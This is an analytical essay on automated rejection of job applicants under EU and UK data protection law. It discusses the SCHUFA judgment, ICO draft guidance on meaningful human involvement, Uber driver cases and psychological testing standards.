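The International Test Commission, which promotes good practice in testing across countries, has preferred guidance to binding rules. In 2006 the commission and the British Psychological Society's testing centre produced the *International Guidelines on Computer-Based and Internet Delivered Testing*. In November 2022 the commission and the Association of Test Publishers published the much longer *Guidelines for Technology-Based Assessment*, which SIOP's *New Guidelines for Technology Based Assessment* recommended to psychologists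 who work with employers. The 2022 guidelines have eleven chapters, which range from writing questions through automated scoring to privacy and fairness, but none is devoted to the decision about a person that follows the test. A separate part on emerging applications discusses artificial intelligence.

They updated the text in July 2025. ATP, the publishers' association, says the additions include guidance on generative AI and its implications for fairness, security and validity, and repeats that none of the guidance is mandatory. Vretta's *Making Sense of the Updated Technology-Based Assessment Guidelines* (2026), a summary by a company that sells assessment software, describes professional responsibility as shifting from doing the work by hand to overseeing the system's design and validation. When AI writes test questions, experts should check that they measure the right thing, and when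 AI scores answers, specialists should evaluate how well and how fairly the model performs.

If Vretta's account is right, the emphasis has moved since 1986 from checking each person's report to checking the system. Checking the system would catch a scoring rule that is wrong for everybody, or for night workers as a group if someone thought to test for it, but it would miss the broken hip. Generative AI also makes checking individual reports harder. The 1986 guidelines assume that a psychologist can trace each sentence in a report to a rule, which may not be possible when a language model writes new sentences for each applicant.

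### Interpreting, deciding and answering for the decision

Interpreting a score means working out what it shows about a particular person. Deciding means choosing what happens to that person. Answering for the decision means explaining and defending it, and accepting the consequences if it was wrong.

In a clinic, one psychologist may do all of this. The comment on Guideline 9 seems to assume this, because in it the same qualified professional judges the report and makes "the final decision". Bersoff and Hofer went further and wanted a qualified practitioner to make the final decision. In recruitment, that would mean psychologists appointing the staff, which few employers would accept.

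In its guidelines, the APA also recognised that psychologists often pass test results to a separate decision-maker, such as a probation officer or a director of college admissions, and it held both responsible for using the test properly. Bersoff and Hofer similarly expected the testing company and the psychologist to both be likely defendants in a lawsuit. A psychologist could not plead ignorance of how the software reached its interpretation, since that would amount to admitting negligence.

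A psychologist's signature on a computer's report is poor evidence that they interpreted it. In 1983 the Kansas licensing board for psychologists asked the state's attorney general whether signing such a report meant taking credit for someone else's work. The attorney general thought that a signature alone did not, and that it depended on whether the psychologist appeared to present the report as their own. Bersoff and Hofer added that retyping the report to make it look personal might count against the psychologist. All of this concerned honesty about who wrote the report, and a psychologist could be honest about that without having read it.

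French psychologists divide the work more clearly. Their ethics committee, the CNCDP, gives opinions on the profession's code of conduct. Two of them concern tests at work, though neither case involved a computer's report. In CNCDP's *Avis N° 99-16*, from January 2000, a job applicant complained about a recruitment firm that had given her several tests, including the Rorschach inkblots. Her only feedback was a telephone call telling her that she was of very average intelligence and had a double personality. The CNCDP found that she was entitled to an understandable account of her results, in a personal meeting with whoever had tested her. It did not object to what the firm told the employer, because a psychologist reporting to a third party should answer only the question asked, in this case whether she suited the post. The employer had told her that she did, but wanted to compare her with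 other candidates before deciding.

In its *Avis N° 97-12* of April 1998, the CNCDP pointed out that psychologists alone are responsible for their conclusions. They must not draw reductive or definitive conclusions about someone's abilities or personality, especially if these could directly affect the person's life, and they must know the data protection law of 1978. A psychologist who passed on "will probably prefer to work alone" without checking it would have trouble defending this under the psychologists' code. But the code binds only psychologists. The CNCDP noted that French law did not regulate who may use tests, so an employer could avoid the code by not hiring a psychologist.

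### Following one rule and breaking the other

Suppose the employer does hire a psychologist, who checks the reports on all 1,000 applicants. At ten minutes each, this takes more than four weeks of full-time work. The psychologist learns about the night shifts, removes the two sentences and sends the employer an accurate description. But nobody at the employer opens the reports. Its software uses only the total scores and rejects everyone below 71, including the applicant with 70.

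The psychologist interpreted the test properly and met the French code. They may not have met the APA's guidelines, under which psychologists share responsibility for how a decision-maker uses the test, because they may have known about the cut-off. The employer broke the human-judgement requirement because nobody influenced who was rejected. A person worked on every case, but their corrections changed only the descriptions, not the totals.

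Now suppose the employer drops both the cut-off and the psychologist. A manager is free to invite anyone, and spends a quarter of an hour on each application with the printed report beside it. The manager likes the applicant's ability score and her experience at the hospital, but the job is in a close team, and the report contains the sentence about working alone. After some hesitation, the manager turns the applicant down.

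This employer has probably met the human-judgement requirement, although lawyers could argue about how well the manager must understand the test. It has not met the professional rule, because no qualified person judged whether the report fitted the candidate. The manager weighed the evidence conscientiously, but part of it was wrong. To avoid both failures, the employer would need someone qualified to check the report before the manager reads it.

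## What counts as a decision, and which tests are covered

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the credit agency involved, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected an argument from the agency similar to one that employers and test publishers could make. An employer that buys finished scores from a publisher can say that the publisher's software sorted the applicants, and the publisher can say that the employer rejected them. The Court held that Article 22(1) of the GDPR applies if three conditions are all met: there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

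### Decisions and their effects

The GDPR does not define "decision". Bygrave, writing about the 1995 Directive, describes a decision as taking an attitude or stance towards a person, and adds that it must bind its maker to some degree, so that they are likely to act on it. A stance that does so is a decision even if it is called "advice". On this definition, a cut-off score that software enforces by itself is clearly a decision, but a score in a report that the employer is free to ignore is not.

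Bygrave gives two reasons why software can be said to make decisions, even though deciding seems to require a mind. First, the steps a program goes through are similar enough to reasoning for the law to treat them alike. Second, whoever is responsible for the programming is a human decision-maker in the background. The second reason works only if, as he holds, "solely" concerns influence on the particular case. Otherwise, the programmer's role would make every automated rejection a human one.

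The British regulator, the ICO, defines a decision more broadly. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), its draft guidance on the British version of the GDPR, defines a decision as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. A score that a manager reads and then disregards could therefore be a decision. The broader definition has limited effect, because the restrictions still do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved before the outcome takes effect.

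A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or duties. Dismissing an employee does, because it ends a contract. Rejecting an applicant usually doesn't, because she had no right to the job. Recruitment cases therefore depend on whether the decision "similarly significantly affects" the applicant. The ICO interprets this phrase as an equivalent impact on someone's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices, and lists recruitment and promotion among the areas to check.

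Some effects at work are too small to count as significant. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, reviews Dutch cases from 2021 about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The Amsterdam District Court regarded Ola's automatic fines for poor performance as significant, but not the automatic allocation of rides, because a driver who misses one ride loses little and only briefly. From these and similar cases, Mike distinguishes failing to match someone with one opportunity from making a judgement that changes the person's standing for the future. The Italian data protection authority's decision on the delivery company Deliveroo concerned the second kind of effect, since the company's software ranked couriers and the ranking determined who could work at peak hours.

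This distinction suits platforms better than ordinary recruitment. The applicant with 70 points has lost one opportunity, and if the employer deletes her score, her standing with other employers is unchanged. But a job matters far more than a ride, and recital 71 of the GDPR specifically mentions recruitment. Mike also accepts that filtering significantly affects applicants' prospects when it keeps whole categories of them from reaching a human reviewer. The applicant's case would be even stronger if a publisher stored her score and supplied it to the next employer she applied to.

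Bygrave thinks the effect can be significant even if nobody gets the job. Suppose the employer with 1,000 applicants sets the cut-off at 95 and nobody reaches it. No applicant has lost out to a rival, and at most 20 could have been hired, but the way the software applied the cut-off has denied all 1,000 the chance of being hired. The case would be different if everyone took the test and the directors then cancelled the posts to save money, because people would have made that decision for reasons unrelated to the scores.

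Bygrave also suggests that the insult of being judged by a machine might itself be the significant effect, at least where nobody would reasonably expect it. He requires that a considerable number of other people also find the reaction reasonable. The argument gets weaker as automated tests become common, because applicants then have reason to expect one.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group has. After SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman whom the Court calls OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked the agency to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets.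 It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself a solely automated decision, given that the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU answered yes, taking the three conditions in turn. It held that "decision" is a broad term, because under recital 71 a decision may include a "measure", and that the term can cover the result of a calculation. It dealt with "solely" in one sentence, reasoning that SCHUFA's scoring is profiling and therefore meets the condition. It considered the lender's behaviour only under the third condition. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score itself affected the applicant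 significantly.

The second step is the least explained and has the largest consequences. The Court examined whether a person took part in calculating the score, which nobody did, but not whether anyone at the bank took part in refusing the loan. The score therefore counts as solely automated even if a bank clerk signs the refusal, though a clerk who often departs from the score may show that the bank does not rely on it strongly.

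The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would escape Article 22, and OQ could not use her right to information about the logic of automated decisions against it. She might have that right against the bank, but the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. To prevent this gap in protection, the Court treated the score itself as a decision wherever it plays "a determining role". SCHUFA's scoring is then prohibited unless an exception in Article 22(2) applies.

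The judgment has many critics. CIPL (2024), an industry-backed policy centre, wants to confine it to the facts of the case, arguing that applying it broadly would lead to "untenable and inconsistent outcomes". *Automated Decision-Making and Algorithmic Management* (Martinović, 2025) notes that many praised it as a landmark, while others accused the Court of "creating systemic fissures" in the GDPR. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it is hard to say where the decision is taken if a lender considers factors besides the score but automatically refuses everyone below a certain score.

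One odd result is that the legality of a calculation now depends on what another company later does with it. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a German regional court's judgment against a credit agency, readily accepts this. The judges wrote that the agency may calculate scores however it likes until it passes a particular score to a particular client and the score significantly affects that client's decision. This is untidy, but confining the judgment to credit agencies would reopen the gap for everyone else who sells scores.

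### A test publisher's fit score

Suppose a publisher runs the test for the employer with 1,000 applicants, using a secret formula to combine each applicant's answers into one "fit score". The employer interviews the 100 applicants with the highest scores. The applicant who scored 70 asks the employer why she was rejected. The employer knows only that the lowest score among those interviewed was 71. The publisher knows the formula but replies that its client made the decision, which leaves her in the same position as OQ.

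Aza (2024), in *Scores as Decisions*, observes that the CJEU did not explicitly discuss workers' rights but considers the judgment significant for algorithmic decisions at work. Martinović explains that the question matters there because automated decisions in recruitment and employment are largely left to the general data protection rules, and the EU's special legislation on platform work does not extend to traditional jobs. In *Impact of the CJEU's Schufa judgment on the use of AI in HR*, the law firm CMS also expects the judgment to reach many new areas, case by case. Its example is software that detects staff taking data out of the company. CMS argues that the software has no significant influence if someone carefully investigates before the employer warns or dismisses anyone.

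The argument for treating the fit score as a decision is strong, since the gap in protection is the same and the CJEU cited e-recruiting to show how broad the term is. However, the court was ruling on a score that one controller sent to another, and SCHUFA determined for itself why and how it processed people's data. Some test publishers, by contrast, only run a test on an employer's instructions, which makes the employer the sole controller. The employer would then be responsible for the score as well as the rejection, and not knowing the formula would be no excuse.

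The publisher's defence is much the same as one the CNIL accepted for recruitment consultancies in 1985, but SCHUFA relied on that argument and lost.

The employer itself produces the ranked list that the European Commission condemned in 1992, so the CJEU has gone further by including a separate company that only supplies the scores. But the Commission did not ask how closely the employer would follow the list, whereas under the SCHUFA judgment the list is a decision only if it plays a determining role in what happens next.

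The same score can therefore be a decision at one company and not at another. Suppose a test publisher runs the same program for two employers, and 400 applicants to each receive a fit score below 60. The first employer rejects 396 of them, while the second reads their applications and interviews 150. A score of 58 is very likely a decision at the first employer and probably not at the second. The 396 rejections are not conclusive, however, because if nearly all of those applicants also lacked a required qualification, the employer might have rejected them without the score.

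An applicant can seldom find out any of this, so it matters who has to prove it. German courts disagreed on that question in 2025, in cases about credit. In the LG Bayreuth case, a series of banks had refused a woman small consumer loans. The court presumed that clients who pay for scores are strongly guided by them, and required the agency to show otherwise. It considered it highly unusual, in mass business, for a bank to check a refusal individually after a bad score. The woman only had to show that particular banks had turned her down.

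Two months later a higher court, OLG Nürnberg (2025), put the burden of proof on the person affected. It reasoned that the agency, like her, cannot see how its clients make decisions. OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025) likewise refused an injunction against scoring to a claimant who had not set out a decision that rested decisively on the score. In Austria, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), the highest administrative court, overturned a ruling because the lower court had treated it as enough that a mail-order company might have relied on a credit score. It held that there must be an actual decision about the person and that the lower court must establish whether the score was decisive for it.

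Requiring an actual decision is reasonable, because a score that nobody uses does no harm, but it is harder to defend making the applicant prove what the employer did internally. Under the Bayreuth approach, she could point to the rejection and the employer's payment for the test, whereas the Nuremberg approach would require evidence that only the employer has.

OLG Nürnberg also limited what counts as a significant effect. The contract must concern an important area of the person's life, and the service must be unavailable elsewhere even on clearly worse terms. These limits may be sensible for loans and phone contracts, but in recruitment they would mean that someone who can still find a worse job is not significantly affected. That hardly fits recital 71, which mentions e-recruiting.

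The court case closest to recruitment concerns job-seekers in Austria. The public employment service developed a program, AMAS, that used characteristics such as age, gender, education and health to estimate each person's chances of finding work and sort people into three groups. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the group with the lowest chances could use most of the support but not the expensive specialised courses. Advisers made the final decision about each person's group.

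Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023) held that the advisers' final say did not settle the matter, since the bank also had the final say on OQ's loan. The service had trained its advisers not to accept the results unquestioningly. The judges accepted that this training might show that the grouping did not depend exclusively on the program, but the program could still be decisive. They sent the case back to the lower court to establish how the service actually used the score.

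In September 2025 the lower court ruled for the employment service. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that it did so mainly because advisers kept full authority and could use further information to override the program. PPC Land reports that the judges gave weight to the interview before every assessment, and saw no sign that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite the service's instructions and controls. Figures on how often advisers departed from the score would be better evidence than the instructions, and easier to compare with the finding in Wiesbaden that banks almost always followed the scores they were given.

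Under the Austrian rulings, a test publisher is not making prohibited decisions merely by selling scores if the employers who buy them really do consider each applicant. But if employers just follow the score, a clause in the publisher's contract saying that the employer makes the final decision will not help the publisher.

### Which tests evaluate a person

Under the 1995 Directive, the software also had to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of someone. Bygrave counts abilities among these aspects, and adds that they must have a degree of complexity. Blood type or reaction speed is not enough by itself, but becomes relevant if the software uses it to judge something like how careful a person is. A history of paying bills late is a personal aspect, but a bank balance is not. He finds it harder to classify a program that refuses someone a pension because of their income and assets. The program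 uses only figures, but together they form a rudimentary profile, and he thinks there are solid grounds for including such a program.

Article 22(1) of the GDPR no longer contains this condition. One could argue for reading it back in, because recital 71 describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects", and the CJEU repeated this description in SCHUFA. Mike cites a Finnish case that weighs against this reading. In 2019 Finland's data protection ombudsman applied Article 22(1) to a lender, Svea Ekonomi, that automatically excluded applicants based on an age limit.

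The ICO, by contrast, considers that a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information, not if it applies a rule that a person has already set. If a shop accepts only certain payment cards, the shop has made the decision and the card reader carries it out. Software does make a decision when it analyses someone's rental history, ratings and behaviour to determine whether they may rent an expensive property.

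The next table applies the three approaches to six ways of screening applicants. In all six, software rejects people and nobody looks at the result. The answers are interpretations of the texts, since courts have not ruled on most of these cases.

| Screening method | Directive, 1995 | GDPR | British draft guidance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required driving licence | no | probably | no |
| Minimum typing speed | doubtful | probably | doubtful |
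| Ability test with a cut-off | yes | yes | probably |
| Personality questionnaire with a cut-off | yes | yes | probably |
| Interview scored by AI | yes | yes | yes |
| Language model rating CVs | yes | yes | yes |

The driving licence check is the most similar to the payment card example. The employer has already decided that drivers need a licence, and the software checks only whether the applicant has one, which is a yes-or-no question. Having a person repeat the check would add little, except where an applicant has ticked the wrong box or is about to get a licence.

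A typing test with a minimum speed of 50 words a minute resembles Bygrave's example of reaction speed, since it takes a single simple measurement. But typing is a learned ability, and Bygrave lists ability as a personal aspect. The test more clearly evaluates a personal aspect if the software also counts corrections and concludes that the applicant is careless. Under the ICO's approach, much depends on whether measuring someone's speed already counts as analysing personal information.

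The ability test and the questionnaire show a difficulty with the British distinction. People wrote the questions, decided which answers earn points and set the cut-off at 65, while the software only adds up the points and compares the total with the cut-off. If applying human rules is never a decision, then no decision is made when a traditional personality test is used to reject 900 people. That reading would exclude the case the European Commission described in 1992. It would also be hard to reconcile with the ICO's statement, in the same guidance, that designing a system does not count as meaningful human involvement.

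The distinction is better drawn between checking a fact and drawing a conclusion about a person. Unlike "she has no licence", "she is not conscientious enough" is a conclusion from her answers, and it remains one even if a psychologist wrote down in advance exactly how to reach it. Mike describes a 2021 case about the delivery company Foodinho in which the Italian authority took a similar view. Employees had set the software's parameters by hand, but no person contributed to the individual outcomes once it was running, so Article 22 applied.

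Even on the strict British reading, a ranking is harder to excuse than a fixed cut-off. With a ranking, nobody at the employer decides in advance that 71 points will be enough and 70 will not, because that depends on the other applicants' scores.

An AI-scored interview may not apply any rule written by a person. The software might compare an applicant's recorded answers with those of people whom managers rated highly in the past, and give her 62 for communication, although nobody has specified what a 62 requires. Some of the data, such as the length of her pauses, may be no more revealing than reaction speed, but the software uses them to score how well she expresses herself.

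A language model, software that can read and write ordinary text, is just as clearly covered if the employer asks it to rate how well each CV suits the job. Coverage is less clear if the employer asks only whether the CV mentions a driving licence, because the model is then looking for a fact, though it may misread the CV. A requirement of "five years' relevant experience" falls in between. If applicants enter the number themselves, the software compares it with five. If the model reads their CVs and works out whether two years in a hospital pharmacy are relevant to a laboratory job, it is evaluating the applicants, although the employer's rule is the same.

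### A good test can still break the rule

Article 22(1) applies however good the test is. Suppose an employer uses a test with a validity of 0.5, and a study of the job has shown that ability and conscientiousness matter for it. Men and women and people of different ethnic origins do equally well on the test, there is no unlawful discrimination, and the employer tells every applicant how it weights the scores. If the software then emails 900 rejections that nobody has looked at, they still breach Article 22(1) unless an exception applies.

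A manager might spend an hour on each application and select people by their handwriting. This method is poor and may be unlawful for other reasons, but the manager has made every decision personally. Validity and fairness between groups are properties of a method, and researchers measure them over many people. The human-judgement requirement instead concerns how an individual applicant came to be rejected.

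The CJEU treated these requirements as separate. German law already allowed scoring only with relevant data and a scientifically recognised statistical method. The Court left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether that law could authorise SCHUFA's scoring, but it set out what they had to check. A national law that permits solely automated decisions must provide for sound statistical procedures, measures against error and discrimination, and the right to human intervention, and the processing must also comply with the GDPR's general principles. In the LG Bayreuth case, the agency described its scoring as a scientifically established procedure. The court used that description to classify the score as a statement of fact, but still found a breach of Article 22.

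Mike reports that the Spanish data protection authority found no solely automated decisions at Caixabank, because employees used their own judgement when setting credit terms for customers the bank had profiled. The authority still fined the bank €6 million for not informing customers properly about the profiles and for relying on invalid consent.

Regulators sometimes mix the questions. In the Svea Ekonomi case, the Finnish ombudsman objected that age does not indicate whether someone is solvent or willing to pay. That criticizes the criterion, and it would apply equally to a loan officer who read every file carefully and then turned people down for their age.

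## When human involvement is real

People write every program, so Bygrave reads "solely" to mean that no person had real influence on the particular outcome. He regards a decision as solely automated if a computer produces the result and nobody actively assesses it before it becomes the decision.

On this reading, a person has to contribute after the computer produces its result and before that result affects the applicant. Programming the system therefore does not count, nor does responding to the applicant's later complaint. But Bygrave's test does not specify how much the person has to do.

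### From token gestures to five criteria

The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which the EU's data protection authorities revised in February 2018, define a solely automated decision as one with no human involvement in the process. A single click by a person would be enough to take a decision outside this definition, so the authorities added that an employer cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies computer-generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be meaningful, not a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

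A trainee told to forward the top 100 names has no authority. A manager who is allowed to overrule the software but does not know what a conscientiousness score measures lacks the competence to do so sensibly. A psychologist with both authority and competence could still fail the test for real human involvement if the screen shows only the number 70.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 22A to it. Under that article, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act also permits many solely automated decisions that the old law prohibited, so the definition now often determines which safeguards an employer must provide, and less often whether the decision is lawful.

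The parallel British rule for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), has had the same definition since the Act amended it. The rule also requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. It covers only "adverse" effects, a limit the EU removed from the wording of its own rule in 1995.

Neither British provision explains "meaningful". In its draft guidance of March 2026, the ICO lists five things that the person involved should do or have. Applied to the employer with 1,000 applicants, they come to this:

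| Criterion in the draft | What it would mean for the manager |
|---|---|
| Reviews the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | Looks at the application before the rejection goes out |
| Is able to influence the outcome | Can stop the software from sending the rejection |
| Has discretion and authority to alter the decision | May invite an applicant with 70 points although the cut-off is 71 |
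| Has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Knows that an applicant with 70 could easily get 72 on a retest |
| Takes into account the relevant data and factors | Reads her answers and her application as well as her total |

The ICO says the list is not exhaustive and expects the reviewer to apply it to every decision about a person. It also asks employers to record how the reviewer was involved.

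The training criterion may be the hardest to meet with newer tools. *Humanless Resources?*, Privacy International's July 2026 investigation of two AI recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts, and that the platforms offered little or no explanation of how they scored CVs. A manager could learn from this that the scores are unreliable, which is one of the limitations the ICO wants reviewers to know about. But training cannot teach a manager the logic of a score if the supplier does not explain it.

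In the ICO's own example of meaningful involvement at work, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and the personnel manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The manager can check whether the employee really was late and ask why. This is much easier than reviewing a low conscientiousness score, which has no comparable fact behind it to check. The ICO accepts that profiling is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the outcome.

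Designing the system does not count as human involvement, because it happens before the software assesses anyone and cannot change a specific outcome. Typing in the data does not count on its own either. A psychologist who spends a year validating a test therefore does not help meet the requirement, though that work may prevent more bad rejections than a manager's quick look at each file.

All five criteria could still change, because the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* was still out for consultation in June 2026 and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), regulations in force since 12 May 2026 also require the ICO to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

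### What British employers told the regulator

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (2026) draws on evidence from more than 30 employers who spoke to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. These employers mostly automated the early stages of hiring, for jobs with many applicants or for graduates with little experience to compare. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Everyone who meets the basic requirements takes an assessment of personality traits the company considers desirable.

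The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers believed they were using decision support. They pointed out that hiring managers review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select by hand the candidates who go through to the next stage. But a manager who has selected 100 people by hand may not have considered the other 900. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Employers also could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications.

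In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks every candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open each candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the greens, may look at some ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as rubber-stamping, and therefore as solely automated decisions. It does not classify the ambers, but an amber candidate seems to be in the same position as the reds if the manager rejects them without reading their answers.

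This manager had access to the answers and the right instructions, but divided up the day poorly. An auditor who read only the training materials would have missed the problem.

The ICO contrasts this with a tool that analyses interview answers and ranks candidates by suitability. A recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, weighs the tool's recommendations, can also consult CVs, and then decides whether each candidate goes forward. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. The tool produces much the same kind of list that the European Commission objected to in 1992, but the process is acceptable because the recruiter reviews every candidate on the list.

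The study shows that employers can sincerely believe they use decision support when they don't. A handful of clear cases would be enough to show that, but the study cannot show how common the mistake is. The ICO planned to scrutinise major employers, who are more likely than a small firm with 15 applicants to struggle to read every application. Those who volunteered may also have been unusually confident about their methods, in which case practice elsewhere could be worse. The ICO calls the findings a snapshot and says the study was not an audit or investigation. The study examined processes, not outcomes, so it does not show whether the candidates marked red would have done the job well.

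Surveys do not show whether human involvement is real, because they depend on how organisations describe themselves. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, only 1 per cent of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024, although 10 per cent of large firms did. Of the organisations that had adopted AI, 84 per cent said they checked its outputs and 67 per cent reported significant checking. The ICO infers that true automated decision-making is rare because many systems retain some human involvement. The ICO's recruitment study weakens that inference, because employers who glance at candidates rated red would presumably also say that they check.

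A survey that asked about rejections produced a much higher figure. The ICO cites a poll of 1,000 British personnel and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely. The two surveys covered different populations, and Zinc sells to recruiters, so the gap between 1 and 37 per cent does not measure how many employers misdescribe what they do. But it suggests that a question about "automated decision-making" may miss much of it.

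### Twenty-nine seconds each

Suppose the employer with 1,000 applicants gives one manager eight hours to review them all. Without a break, the manager has about 29 seconds for each applicant. If the questionnaire has 60 statements, the manager would have to read about two answers a second and would have no time left for the application form.

Few managers would divide the day equally among the applicants. Spending three minutes on each of the 100 highest scorers takes five hours, and the remaining three hours allow 12 seconds for each of the other 900. A sensible manager who wants to choose good interviewees, and is not trying to evade the law, therefore ends up doing much the same as the manager in the ICO's case study.

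None of the tests sets a minimum time, and some applications need very little. If the job requires a nursing qualification and the applicant has none, 12 seconds is enough. Employers can also remove such applicants beforehand with yes-or-no "kill questions". The ICO treats these like the shop's card reader, as applying a rule rather than making a decision. If 300 of the 1,000 applicants fail at that point, the manager has 41 seconds for each of the others, which is still too short to notice that an applicant's low sociability score comes from two years of night shifts.

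At five minutes per applicant, the employer would need about 83 hours, or just over two working weeks, to fill 20 posts. That is roughly four hours per hire, which is substantial but not absurd. The company with 10,000 applications would need about 833 hours, or nearly 21 weeks of one person's time, which is about eight hours per post.

The ICO reports that the tension between efficiency and review was most noticeable when employers rejected candidates. It lets employers either involve someone meaningfully in each decision about each candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards the law then requires.

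### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

The most detailed court test of a company's claim to human review involved drivers, not job applicants. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers went to court in Amsterdam. EU Law Analysis (2021) reports that the case depended mainly on whether the decisions were "solely" automated.

Uber explained that its software only detected possible fraud. A specialist team then investigated, following internal protocols and using its own knowledge and experience. Two members had to agree before Uber closed an account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that, based on this explanation, the court accepted that human involvement had been meaningful.

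On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber again relied on its two-person team, whose protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's information. But Uber did not explain how the team had influenced the decisions about these three drivers, and nothing showed that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the team worked in Kraków, and that Uber had not shown its investigations to be much more than "a purely symbolic act".

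The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made it plausible enough that a person had really intervened.

Uber seems to have described its procedure in much the same way to both courts. The District Court treated the description as sufficient, but the Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the procedure had made a difference in these particular cases. The appeal court's approach is better, because an employer can write a good protocol that nobody follows. It also puts the burden of explaining on the company, much as the Bayreuth court did with the credit agency.

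The interview is a less reliable sign of real human involvement than the ruling might suggest. An employee who has already decided to close the account can hold a conversation without reconsidering, while someone else may study a file for an hour without calling the driver. But a conversation leaves evidence and can bring up an explanation the software did not have. An employer with 900 rejections cannot hold interviews at this stage. The nearest substitute would be a short note about the particular applicant, explaining why the manager agreed with the score.

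The question arose partly because the drivers wanted to know how Uber had reached its decisions. Metikoš (2023) notes that scholars disagree about whether the GDPR's right to such information covers all automated decisions or only those under Article 22. The court rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding the information. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court found Uber had still not complied and imposed €584,000 in penalties.

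The Court of Appeal ruled on Ola the same day. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that drivers had asked about a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile", and that the court required oversight to be meaningful and not a token act. The court ordered Ola to give them the information. The case gives less guidance on what a reviewer has to do. The lower court had considered deductions from a driver's earnings in 2021, but the system that made them was entirely automated (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021), so there was no reviewer to assess.

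### The 2026 fine and the timing of review

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber had temporarily blocked drivers whom its systems flagged for suspected fraud, and blocked others, sometimes permanently, because of low customer ratings. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", as CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) puts it.

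Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final decision. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent closures, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

The dispute about permanent closures is factual, while the temporary blocks raise a question of timing. Even if a person reviewed every suspected fraud before Uber permanently closed an account, the driver had already lost income during the temporary block. A review protects people only from decisions that come after it. The British draft likewise requires human involvement before the employer applies the decision.

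In hiring, the equivalent would be software that rejects 900 applicants on Monday and a manager who reads their files on Friday, when the interview places may already be filled.

The European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of its joint enforcement action for 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

### Partial reviews and perfect agreement

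The ICO requires human involvement for every candidate, not only for those who score highest. If a manager reads only the top 100 of 1,000 applications, the computer may have made the decisions on the other 900, even though it only supported the manager's decisions on the first 100. The employer can argue that the manager was free to open any application and had the authority to intervene, but unused authority has no influence on the decision about the applicant in 640th place.

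It makes little difference if the manager reads down the ranked list and stops after finding enough good candidates, because the software has decided who is at the bottom. Before computers, a manager might also have stopped halfway through a pile of letters, which was unfair to those at the bottom but not automated.

A manager with limited time might do better to focus on the applicants closest to the cut-off, say those ranked from 60th to 150th. The score is least reliable for separating these people, who would include the applicant with 70 points. This is quite a sensible way to find good staff, but the 850 people ranked below 150th would still have grounds for complaint under the ICO's draft.

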